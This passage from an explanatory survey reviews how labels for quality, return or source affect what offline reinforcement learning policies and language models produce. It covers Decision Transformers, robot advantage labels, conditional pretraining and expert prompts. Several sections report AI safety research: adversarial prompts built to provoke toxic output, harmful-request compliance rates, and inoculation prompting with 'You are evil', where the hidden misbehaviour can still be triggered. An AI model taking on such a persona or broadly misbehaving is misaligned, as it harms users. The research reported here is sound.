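| Medium | 56.9 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 57.8 | – | 65.5 |
| Medium-replay | 26.9 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 57.4 | – | 77.1 |
| Medium-expert | 71.7 | 104.3 | 100.8 | 100.0 | – | 99.1 |
| AntMaze | 16.7 | 41.4 | 19.8 | 25.6 | 53.5 | 11.4 |
| Kitchen | 51.5 | 36.7 | – | 1.0 | 54.0 | 18.9 |

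The simple network performed nearly as well as the transformer on the running robots, so return conditioning does not depend on a sophisticated model. The simple network did need more capacity than is usual in standard reinforcement learning. Emmons and colleagues explain that it has to represent the behaviour that leads to every return, including the low ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting, helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

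Prediction error was a poor guide to which settings would achieve the highest returns. On the Kitchen data, three settings had almost the same error on held-out recordings, but their returns differed by a factor of up to 1.4. Similarly, in chess, how often a model matches human moves is a poor measure of how well it plays.

The choice of what to condition on made the largest difference. In AntMaze, conditioning on a goal location scored twice as high as conditioning on a return. In Kitchen, conditioning on a high return nearly always failed, while conditioning on a state with all the chores done scored 54.0. The return requested in Kitchen was above the maximum score, which may partly explain the failure. A goal is also more informative, because it specifies where to go, while a high return indicates only that the episode went well. But choosing a goal requires knowing what earns the reward,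 which a dataset of scored episodes may not reveal.

The Decision Transformer also fell short of an ideal predictor on AntMaze. Each episode either succeeds or fails, so an ideal predictor conditioned on success should give the same policy as cloning only the successful episodes. The Decision Transformer scored less than half as much as such a clone. Part of the gap may be due to tuning, since Emmons and colleagues tuned their clones thoroughly but ran the Decision Transformer with its default settings.

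Filtering can also fail by discarding good demonstrations when there are few to begin with. In one of the Kitchen datasets, every demonstration completes all the chores. Plain cloning scored 65.0 on that small dataset, but keeping only the top 10% of the data lowered the score to 4.0.

CQL scores much higher here than in the Decision Transformer paper. Chen and colleagues copied its scores from the original CQL paper, and Emmons and colleagues say those scores came from an earlier version of the datasets, which had errors. On the corrected medium-replay data for the three running robots, CQL scored 77.1 and the Decision Transformer 62.0. But CQL's results can be hard to reproduce. Emmons and colleagues got only 11.4 from it in AntMaze, compared with a published average of 50.6.

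The measured benefit of conditioning depends just as much on the baseline. On the medium-expert data for the walking robot, Chen and colleagues reported a score of 36.6 for plain cloning, while Emmons and colleagues reported 107.5. Conditioning seems to triple the first score but gives no improvement over the second.

### When estimating values wins

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, give a theoretical account of when value-based learning should win. Let $C$ measure how badly the data match the best policy. It is 1 if that policy produced the data, and larger if the data contain some of its actions too rarely. Suppose there are $|\mathcal S|$ states, episodes last about $H$ steps, the data contain $N$ steps, and no episode can earn more than 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the policies fall short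 of the best possible return by at most

$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C-1)H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal S|H}{N}, \qquad \text{value-based: } \sqrt{\frac{C|\mathcal S|H}{N}} + \frac{C|\mathcal S|H}{N}.$$

More data reduce every term except the first one for cloning, which comes from copying the sources' mistakes. For example, suppose there are 100 states, episodes of 100 steps and a million recorded steps. With perfect data, cloning falls short by at most 0.01 and the value-based method by at most 0.11, so cloning has the better guarantee. If $C$ rises to 1.1, the limit for the value-based method rises only to about 0.12, but the limit for cloning rises to 5, which guarantees nothing because no policy can fall short by more than 1.

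Filtering brings $C$ closer to 1 but also reduces $N$. It therefore helps most when the dataset is large and its best episodes are very good, as in the medium-expert data, where filtered cloning scored highest of the methods in the table.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that value-based learning can outperform cloning even on nearly perfect data if only a few moments are critical. A robot crossing a wide hall can take many routes, but it must steer precisely through the doorway. A clone is trained to copy the expert's route everywhere, whereas a method that uses rewards can learn that most routes across the hall are good enough.

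Their experiments suggest that mistakes in the data can even be useful. On three robot-arm tasks, policies cloned from an expert succeeded 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of the time. CQL trained on the same amount of data from a noisy expert, including failed attempts, succeeded 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4% of the time, compared with 23.5%, 49.7% and 51.9% when trained on the expert's data. Unlike data from an expert that never strays, the noisy data show what happens after a mistake, so CQL can learn which actions to avoid and how to recover. Filtering would have removed much of that information. CQL needed tuning to achieve these successes, and before tuning it often did no better than cloning. The experiments did not include return conditioning.

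In *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) combine the two approaches. They train a second network, called a critic, to predict the average return after each action and how much it varies. They then train the Decision Transformer to copy recorded actions, and penalize it when the critic predicts a return below the target for its chosen action. They report better results than with return conditioning alone, both in random environments and on D4RL.

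They also point out a problem that arises even without luck in the environment. Some episodes earn a high return through risky actions that a network can't copy accurately. Asking for the highest return selects those actions, although asking for a lower return that the network can reproduce would earn more on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still calls stitching, or combining parts of different episodes, the central limitation of Decision Transformers.

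### Asking a robot for better-than-expected actions

The company Physical Intelligence has used a related method on real robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Instead of a return, its label records whether an action went better than expected. Training involves four steps:

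1. The robot attempts a task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. An operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict, from any moment in an attempt, how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
3. Each action gets an advantage, which compares the prediction before it with what happened over the next 50 steps and the prediction after them. If the advantage is above a threshold, the model's input during training includes the words "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The operators' corrections always count as positive.
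4. The model learns to reproduce all the actions, good and bad, given their labels. In use, it always gets the positive label.

Amin and colleagues can repeat the process with attempts by the improved model.

This label is less affected by luck than a full return, because the prediction after 50 steps estimates an average over many possible continuations and only luck within those 50 steps can change the label. The method also has a theoretical guarantee that an ideal policy conditioned on the positive label achieves at least as high a return as the policy that produced the data, which here is a mixture of human operators and earlier versions of the model.

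The threshold sets how selective the request is. Amin and colleagues usually chose it so that about 40% of the actions in new attempts counted as positive. If 40% of the actions recorded in a situation are positive, conditioning multiplies their probability by 2.5 and removes the rest. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the model was already reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10%, which gives a factor of about 10.

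The method worked well on long physical tasks. On the two hardest, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the final model had more than twice as many successes per hour and about half as many failures as a model that had label-based pre-training and demonstrations of the task but no practice of its own. The final model succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, and it once made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. In another test, people counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of practice, the model met that standard 97% of the time.

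It is harder to tell how much of this came from the labels, because Amin and colleagues did not train a model on the same new attempts without labels. Corrections cannot be the only cause, since the model in the T-shirts-and-shorts task learned from 300 attempts of its own per round, with no corrections, and its output per hour still rose by 50% over two rounds. The espresso model, by contrast, learned from 414 attempts of its own and 429 with corrections. For the collar test, Amin and colleagues report no corrections in the main text but list 658 attempts with corrections in the appendix.

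The best evidence that the labels help comes from comparing them with two other methods that used the same data. Advantage-weighted regression is a form of cloning that gives more weight to actions with a high advantage, and so resembles filtering. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On the T-shirts-and-shorts task, both did far worse than label conditioning and hardly better than the model that had not practised, so new data alone were evidently not enough. But the weighted clone started from a model without label-based pre-training, so weighting may work better than this result suggests.

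A later paper on robot policies, *ExToken* (2026), classifies the method as offline reinforcement learning. This seems right, because the method uses a value estimate to identify good actions and conditioning only to get the model to take them. Each round makes one step of policy improvement over the recorded behaviour. When Kumar and colleagues tested a one-step method on noisy Atari data, it did significantly worse than CQL, which improves its policy many times on the same data. Physical Intelligence makes up for this by collecting new attempts and repeating the process.

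### Which bars the policies clear

Return conditioning scores well above the average of its sources when the recorded policies differ in skill. In the medium-expert data for the walking robot, the two sources score about 70 and 105, which average about 88. The Decision Transformer scored 108.1 and RvS 106.0, both roughly matching the better source.

The medium-replay data give a rough test of whether return conditioning can outperform its best source. Recording stopped when the learning agent reached the medium level, so the agent's best version should be about as good as the medium policy. Cloning the medium policy gives an estimate of that level, though cloning may lose some of the policy's skill.

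| Robot | Clone of the medium policy | Decision Transformer on medium-replay | CQL on medium-replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 42.6 | 36.6 | 47.3 |
| Hopper | 52.9 | 82.7 | 97.8 |
| Walker | 75.3 | 66.6 | 86.1 |

By this measure, return conditioning outperformed its best source on one robot out of three, and CQL did so on all three.

Key-to-Door is the clearest case of a model clearing all three bars. Its training data came only from a random policy that succeeded 3.1% of the time, so each bar is 3.1%, and the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time. But the data already contained successful episodes, and the model only had to produce such episodes reliably. It went a little further in another test by Chen and colleagues, where it trained on random walks through a small network and then had to find the shortest path between points. There, 15.8% of the paths it produced were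 new combinations of pieces of the recorded walks.

The Atari comparison of 126% with 101% covers the whole dataset, so it supports only the claim that the model beats the average of its sources. Lee and colleagues also compared the model's three best episodes in each game with the best score in the data, and found significant improvements in a number of games. Those episodes show what the model can sometimes do, but its average score could still be below that of the best recorded agent.

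The robot model clearly outperformed its own earlier versions. Whether it outperformed the people who taught it is unknown, because Amin and colleagues did not include the human operators in their comparison. They say that the model folded T-shirts and shorts nearly as fast as the expert who had collected the data, and that this speed made its mistakes hard to correct.

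## Do quality labels in training lift a language model above its data?

Engineers can label text much as Physical Intelligence labelled its robots' actions. Researchers call this conditional training, and it works as follows:

1. Split each document into short stretches, such as sentences or lines of code.
2. Score every stretch with an automatic classifier.
3. Put a "good" token before each stretch that scores above a threshold, and a "bad" token before the others.
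4. Train a language model to predict all of it, good and bad.
5. When using the model, start it off with the "good" token.

A model trained with quality labels produces much less unwanted text, and on some benchmarks it does better than one trained on the same text without labels. But none of the main studies shows such a model writing better than the best text in its data.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) recount how the idea developed in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. CTRL, a 2019 model, learned from documents that began with a code for their origin, so users could choose a kind of text by giving its code. Quark and Chain of Hindsight added quality measurements after the main training, and asking for a high score then produced text that people preferred. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, moved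 the quality labels into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large general collection of text.

### Why keep the bad text?

Labelling bad text instead of deleting it lets a model still learn from it. A rude forum post, for example, may explain correctly how to fix an engine. A model that has never seen an insult or a scam may also be bad at recognising one.

Deleting bad text also has advantages. Training on it takes time that could be spent on good text, so if good text is plentiful, deletion loses little. Labelling bad text instead leaves the bad behaviour in the model, where a "bad" token or a clever prompt can bring it out.

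### Toxicity, personal information and code style

Korbak and colleagues trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens each. The three tasks were to avoid toxic text, to avoid personal information such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and to write Python code that follows PEP8, the language's style guide. Each task had an automatic scorer. For toxicity, it was a classifier that estimated the probability that a passage is toxic.

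They compared ordinary pretraining with five methods that use the scores.

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Keep it, with a "bad" label | On every task, no other method was better in both output and capability |
| Filtering | Delete it and repeat the rest | Best or second-best output, but the largest loss of capability on two tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | Train the model to make it less probable | Much less toxicity, but little effect on the other two tasks |
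| Reward-weighted regression | Give it less weight | Slightly better output, significant loss of capability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Give it less weight if it scores below what the model expected | Slightly better output, significant loss of capability |

The average toxicity score of unprompted text was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, a reduction by a factor of about 13. The score was still falling when training ended.

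Whether conditional training reduces capability depends on the measure. Korbak and colleagues mainly measured how closely a model's probabilities matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model, and here conditional training did somewhat worse than ordinary pretraining. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), conjectures that this is partly an artefact, because GPT-3's text lacks the labels that conditional models are trained with. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the conditional models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary ones.

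On code, however, the models trained for good style solved fewer problems than the ordinary model on HumanEval, which checks whether programs work. Conditional training did no better on this test than filtering or the weighted methods. The label recorded only whether code was tidy, so there was no reason to expect it to make the code correct.

Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output. Over ten rounds, it used its most successful prompts as examples for writing new ones. After the last round, the conditional models still scored up to ten times better than the ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information. But every method's scores worsened from round to round without levelling off.

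### When the surrounding text outweighs the label

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why prompts have so much power. Suppose a model has learned from both Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, it must infer the source $f$ from the preceding text $c$, so its prediction for the next token $x$ is

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_f p(x \mid c, f)\, p(f \mid c).$$

Whoever writes the prompt controls $p(f \mid c)$, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit can make the model continue like Reddit. An ideal predictor that receives $f$ as an input does not need to infer it and uses $p(x \mid c, f)$ directly.

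A real network will use the label only as much as training rewards it for doing so. The most that a label $F$ can reduce the loss on the coming text $Y$ is

$$I(Y; F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the text. If nine toxic sentences come before the tenth, a "bad" label on the tenth is hardly news, and the network learns little from it. This may also be why the StarCraft agents ignored the game's result when they received it as an input.

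Castillo and colleagues spliced together segments of text so that earlier text was a poorer guide to what came next. They also gave the labels a separate channel, which affects how the model processes the text but is not affected by it. Their three-billion-parameter model uses 844 labels for features of the coming text instead of "good" and "bad". It was easier to steer than a comparable open model, and it withstood adversarial prompts that defeated ordinary prompting. Few of the features describe how good a text is, so these results show that labels can help control a model, not that they make it more competent.

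### Labels that name a source

A web page's address can serve as a ready-made label. Gao and colleagues put the name of the website before each document for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters and 160 billion training tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for ordinary pretraining. Ordinary pretraining needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score.

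This improvement did not require naming any source when using the model. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average was still 56.7%, so it was evidently enough for the addresses to mark which documents belong together.

Starting the prompt with a source's web address also changed the model's output. On a test of common-sense questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a real trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address made toxic output several times rarer.

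Gao and colleagues also made up an address for each of the ten benchmarks, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a science quiz, without testing alternatives first. The invented addresses raised the average from 56.7% to 57.2%, but raised an ordinary model's average by only 0.1 points. Using a made-up address is a small case of what Sutskever proposed, which was to request a source that does not exist. The model has to predict what such a site would publish from the words in its address.

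These gains are in competence, and the addresses seem to have done little for truthfulness in particular. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat human falsehoods, training with addresses raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but training the ordinary model on more data raised it to 37.8%.

Source labels can also hurt. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) created 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five either-or choices. They trained models on sentences from all of them, with half of the sentences labeled with some or all of the five choices. They then tested whether each model could grammatically finish a sentence when given only its beginning, without labels.

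| Choices labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Higuchi and colleagues examined the networks' internal states and found that, given only five tokens, models trained with three or five labels identified the grammar no better than chance. With longer prompts, these models caught up, and some did slightly better than the model trained without labels. A label that makes the source obvious in training seems to weaken a model's ability to infer the source from a few words, which is a problem for anyone who asks short questions without a label.

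### Learning which sources to trust

Gao and colleagues suggest that a model trained with source labels may learn by itself to give more weight to useful sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about them. The training data also included statements identifying the person behind each alias. Statements that began with one random tag always agreed with the answers, while those that began with another never did.

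They then trained the model on new statements about new aliases, with no questions. All of these statements were true, and only the tags differed. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new people better if their statements had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to take in more from a source that had been accurate before, although nothing in the second round of training rewarded this.

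The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found an exception they could not explain. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag.

Relying on these tags can also mislead a model. In a variation where statements with the reliable tag were occasionally false, the model learned those false statements more readily than true statements with the unreliable tag.

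### Quality labels on larger models

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 12 billion parameters on documents with quality labels. A separate language model rated each document's writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and concision, then gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. That score, put into words from "low" to "high", became the label at the start of the document.

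In one experiment, researchers continued training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on about 106 billion tokens and labelled only some of the maths and code. The table shows how the label they used after training affected the model's scores on two maths tests (GSM8K and MATH) and two coding tests (HumanEval and MBPP), and its average across all eight tests.

| Training and label at use | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of eight tests |
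|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 29.7 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 52.5 | 46.8 |
| Trained with labels, none at use | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| "Low" | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| "Medium-low" | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| "Medium" | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| "Medium-high" | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| "High" | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

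These labels helped the model only when it also received one at use, whereas Gao and colleagues' addresses helped even without one. Cui and colleagues chose the best of the five labels by trying them all on the tests themselves, so their reported result slightly overstates the gain. Asking for "high" without trying the others would still have gained 4.9 points.

In maths, labels for higher quality mostly gave higher scores. On MBPP, however, "low" did slightly better than "high", so the improvement there can't have come from asking for quality. It may have come from any label marking the text as maths or code, since only those had labels.

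The "high" label did even worse in a version of the experiment that used only code, scoring 36.0 on HumanEval compared with 44.8 for "medium-low". Only about 3.5% of the code had the top label, and much of that followed narrow templates. Programs written under the "high" label were usually longer and more often needed software that wasn't installed. The judge's labels apparently reflected how conventional and professional the code looked rather than how good it was. On the original MBPP test, the "high" label cut the score from 49.6 to 21.8, mostly because the model gave its functions more descriptive names than the ones the test required. Cui and colleagues corrected for this in the scores above by supplying the names.

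Labels also helped when they trained a model from scratch, raising the average from 43.1 to 48.7. The gain was smaller in later fine-tuning on carefully selected examples, at 0.8 to 1.7 points, presumably because there was less bad text to tell apart. A 12-billion-parameter model that had already seen 18 trillion tokens scored 92.1 on GSM8K before further training on maths. Afterwards it scored 87.5 with labels and 78.3 without, so the labels only reduced the decline.

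Replacing the one-word label with a sentence or two of criticism raised the average further, to 55.7. An unlabelled model given the same choice of 50 critiques at inference averaged 49.6.

### Labels against deletion

Cui and colleagues also tested the effect of deleting weaker documents. They trained models on maths documents with only the top score, the top two scores, or the top three. Keeping more documents was consistently better, and the model trained only on the top-scoring documents eventually got worse as it repeated them. All three versions had labels, so the experiment shows that keeping mediocre text helps, but not how much of the benefit depends on labelling it. The experiment also didn't test the worst text, which scored 1 or 2.

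Keeping weaker text can improve a model even without labels. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that loosely filtered web text can produce a better model than heavily filtered text if the model is large enough and trains for long enough. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that when the best text is scarce, loosening the filter is better than repeating that text. With ten times as much data, little repetition was necessary and quality mattered more. Some of the advantage that studies attribute to labels may therefore come from having more text.

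Gao and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem, because no model ran short of text. Selecting the best 70% of documents raised the average from 55.7% to 56.0%, while adding addresses raised it to 56.7%. But the same classifier had already filtered that collection, so a second round of selection had less left to improve.

Removing harmful text from training data can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, fine-tuned them on maths, and then measured how often they complied with such requests. A model trained on unfiltered text complied 38.8% of the time, and one trained only on the safest text complied 43.8% of the time. Rewriting harmful text to explain its dangers, and adding examples of refusals and moral lessons, lowered the rate to 20.0%.

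They got it down to about 8% with a warning token scattered through harmful passages during pretraining. At use, a search program extends several possible continuations at once, and at each step it discards the half where the model gives the warning token the highest probability of coming next. The label lets the search filter the output using the model's own ability to recognise harmful text, rather than serving as a request for good text. Allie's search similarly used the network's own predictions of who would win.

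*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment but varied when the interventions began. With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was again the least safe before any fine-tuning. The safest models had safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining and the rewritten and labelled text after that. The search program worked best when the warning tokens were present from the start of pretraining.

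Deletion did work well for Korbak and colleagues. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found that removing discussions of AI from the training text made models less likely to misbehave, although adding examples of well-behaved AI systems helped far more. The results may differ because the tests differ: a model can avoid producing insults or phone numbers just because it has seen few of them, but to refuse a harmful request it must recognise that the request is harmful.

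### Labels from the start or only at the end

Most developers first pretrain a model on everything and correct its behaviour later. Korbak and colleagues compared this with labelling from the start, using the same total amount of text. On personal information, where lower is better, the model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when labels were introduced halfway and 0.0023 when they were introduced for the last tenth of training. It also took ten rounds of adversarial prompts to make the model with labels throughout as bad as a fine-tuned model was after one.

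Maini and colleagues found a larger difference. The model complied with about 8% of harmful requests when warning tokens were included in pretraining, compared with about 30% when they appeared only in fine-tuning. But the model with the early tokens also seems to have been trained on the rewritten text and moral lessons, so the timing of the tokens may explain only part of the gap.

### Compared with the best text in the data

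A model could not have beaten its best sources on the measures Korbak and colleagues used, because plenty of sentences on the web are already perfectly polite and contain no personal information, and plenty of code follows the style guide. A model trained with quality labels can at most produce such text every time, which puts it far above the average of its data and level with the best.

Mathematics and coding leave a model more room to surpass its sources, but Cui and colleagues compared models only with other models. They would have had to grade the solutions in the top-scoring documents on the same scale as the labelled model's own to show that it had surpassed them. The labels also brought in knowledge from outside the text, because the judge that assigned them was a 30-billion-parameter model, several times the size of the one being trained.

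*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) comes closest to an exception. It describes a common kind of filter, a classifier that picks out web pages resembling a small high-quality collection. Models trained on the pages it picked could do better than models trained on the high-quality collection itself. This finding is about which text is best to learn from, and the models may still write less well than the people who wrote either set of text.

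### Naming the bad trait instead

Inoculation prompting reverses the usual procedure. Developers begin every training example with an instruction that names a bad trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leave the instruction out when the model is used. The method is meant for cases when developers have to fine-tune a model on examples that teach something useful along with something bad. A narrow fault in such examples can spread, as when models trained to write insecure code start to misbehave in unrelated conversations.

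The instruction acts as a "bad" label that the model learns to associate with the trait. If the model already predicts that a malicious assistant will write insecure code, training on the examples should do little to change its behavior without the instruction.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained this way very rarely show the trait by default, but they have still learned it. In the insecure-code experiment, the prompt "You are evil" easily brought out the wider misbehaviour. "You write insecure code" also brought it out to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had this effect. The models had linked the misbehaviour to code as well as to malice, so an innocent request could trigger it.

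The method also depends on finding an instruction that the model already associates with the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that inoculation is more effective when the instruction strongly brings out the trait before training. Its own instructions often failed to do so, perhaps because the model refused to follow them. It then tried ten rewordings, and the most effective was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

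## Does prompting for an expert make a language model more competent?

Someone who begins a prompt with "You are an expert chemist" is trying to condition a model without special labels in its training data. The model must have learned from ordinary text what kind of writing tends to follow such words. In tests on models trained to follow instructions, these prompts have changed accuracy very little. Mistakes in the prompt affect accuracy much more, and for the worse.

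### Inferring the author's skill

The case for expert prompts rests on the hypothesis that a model can predict text better by estimating the author's skill from the text so far and continuing at that level. One person often writes a whole document, so good and bad work don't usually alternate at random within it. Similarly, a model without source labels has to infer whether it is continuing Wikipedia or Reddit.

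Suppose half of all programmers are careful and leave a subtle bug in 10% of their functions, while the other half are careless and leave a subtle bug in 50% of theirs. Suppose also that careful programmers are four times as likely as careless ones to start a file with a comment promising careful work. The table shows how often an ideal predictor would write a correct function next.

| Code so far | Without the comment | With the comment |
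|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 82% |
| Three correct functions | 84% | 88% |
| Three buggy functions | 50% | 51% |

An author's claim to be skilled is much weaker evidence than a sample of the author's work. The comment helps when there is no other evidence about the author, but after three buggy functions it is nearly useless, because a careless author is 125 times as likely as a careful one to have written them.

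*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) provides some direct evidence that networks estimate skill. It used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal state, on a language model trained on chess games. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 significantly better with the trained network than with one with random weights, so training had apparently taught the network something about skill. A probe can show that this information is present, but not that the network uses it to choose moves.

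### Buggy code in the prompt

The clearest early test of the hypothesis is in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on code from GitHub. For each of 30 programming problems, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error. They then tested Codex on 158 problems using three sets of prompts. One set put three correctly solved examples before each problem, another put three subtly wrong ones, and the third had no examples. The problem being tested never appeared among the examples, so Codex could not copy a wrong answer to it.

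Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones, so its default was below the best it could do. An ideal predictor would show the same pattern.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples. Only the gap between accuracy after clean examples and after buggy ones got worse with size. We would expect this if small models can neither detect a subtle bug nor write much better code after clean examples.

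The Codex paper argues that the bugs probably didn't confuse the model much by being unlike its training data, since GitHub has plenty of poor code and the researchers chose a common kind of bug. It is harder to rule out that three wrong solutions in a row indicated to Codex that the task was to write wrong solutions, whoever the author was, which would also make its code worse.

The paper classifies the result as misalignment because Codex could have written better code and did not. As one remedy, it suggests labeling training code by quality and asking for the "high quality" label when using the model. Cui and colleagues later tried a similar method, and their top label made code worse in some tests.

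### Mistakes in the prompts of newer models

Several later studies of code measure something different from the Codex result, though they appear to repeat it. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), models had to finish a function whose first part contained a potential bug. On one set of problems, their success rate fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3%. But to succeed they had to work around the bug, which is harder than writing a new function below a bad one. In some cases the models' usual completions did not change, so they had not reacted to the bug.

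*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on bug-prone code. GPT-4 completed 12% of it correctly, against 30% of ordinary code, and 44% of the models' bugs were identical to historical ones. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models wrote buggy versions more often than fixed ones, although their training data contained more fixes than bugs. Scoring the two versions by their least probable token instead favored the fixed version. Size made almost no difference among models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. Neither study varied the apparent skill of the code's author, but both show that a code model's default output can include many of its sources' mistakes, so a good cue might help.

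Newer general models are also sensitive to mistakes in the prompt. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a problem and a wrong answer to it, presented either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. Performance fell by 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding. In smaller models, it fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

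Unlike the Codex experiment, this one shows the model a wrong answer to the same question it must solve. The model could therefore fail by copying that answer or deferring to the user, without estimating anyone's skill. Even a correct example made models repeat its approach and explore fewer alternatives, which suggests that copying explains much of the effect.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the better successor to the Codex test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived one by one. They then rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share were wrong. The score for each turn depended only on whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an old mistake did not automatically count against it again.

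The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the models made at turn 100. Accuracy also fell over a long conversation when the history was perfect, so length alone caused some of the decline. Larger models were no less affected by the mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that errors lead to more errors because models are trained to predict likely continuations, and further errors are likely after many errors. Copying is a poor explanation because each turn required a different sum.

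Models that answer at once have a strong tendency to continue at the level of the text so far, but models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Further training can also reduce it. When Nam and colleagues put artificial mistakes into the prompts during reinforcement learning, performance after bad prompts was 43% to 60% better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

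### Chess ratings in ordinary text

Chess models trained with ratings as an input adjust their play to the rating over much of the range. The training data of general language models also includes game records with ratings in the header. In 2023 people found that one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, played quite good chess when given the start of a game record to complete.

Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, used a header that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen and gave ratings of 2900 and 2800. He wrote that this mattered "not that much", but he did not run a comparison. *Debunking the Chessboard*, a blog post based on several hundred games, compared two headers. One described a world championship match between Carlsen, rated 2885, and Ian Nepomniachtchi, rated 2812. The other had invented players rated 2737 and 2612 at a tournament in Rennes.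 Counting illegal moves as losses, the model performed at a rating of 1742 with the first header and 1752 with the second. The post reports an uncertainty of about 50 points, so the results are indistinguishable.

Both headers described elite players, so the comparison cannot show whether ratings of 1200 would have made the model weaker. But asking for a rating of 2885 did not produce play anywhere near that level. The sampling temperature mattered far more. Raising it from 0 to 0.8 lowered the model's rating by more than 200 points.

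A prompt told GPT-4, a chat model, that it was a top international grandmaster playing a serious game. It played at a rating of about 1305 and made an illegal move in 32% of its games against the Stockfish engine. *Debunking the Chessboard* suggests that fine-tuning for chat may be the cause. Its training probably didn't lack good chess, because according to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games only from players rated 1800 or higher. If OpenAI filtered GPT-3.5's training data in the same way, the ratings in it varied less, which would help explain why the headers had so little effect.

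The moves seem to affect the model more than the header does. When Carlini started a game with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, the model brought out its own king in reply. This was a terrible move but a good prediction, because people who play this opening are usually joking and their opponents often join in.

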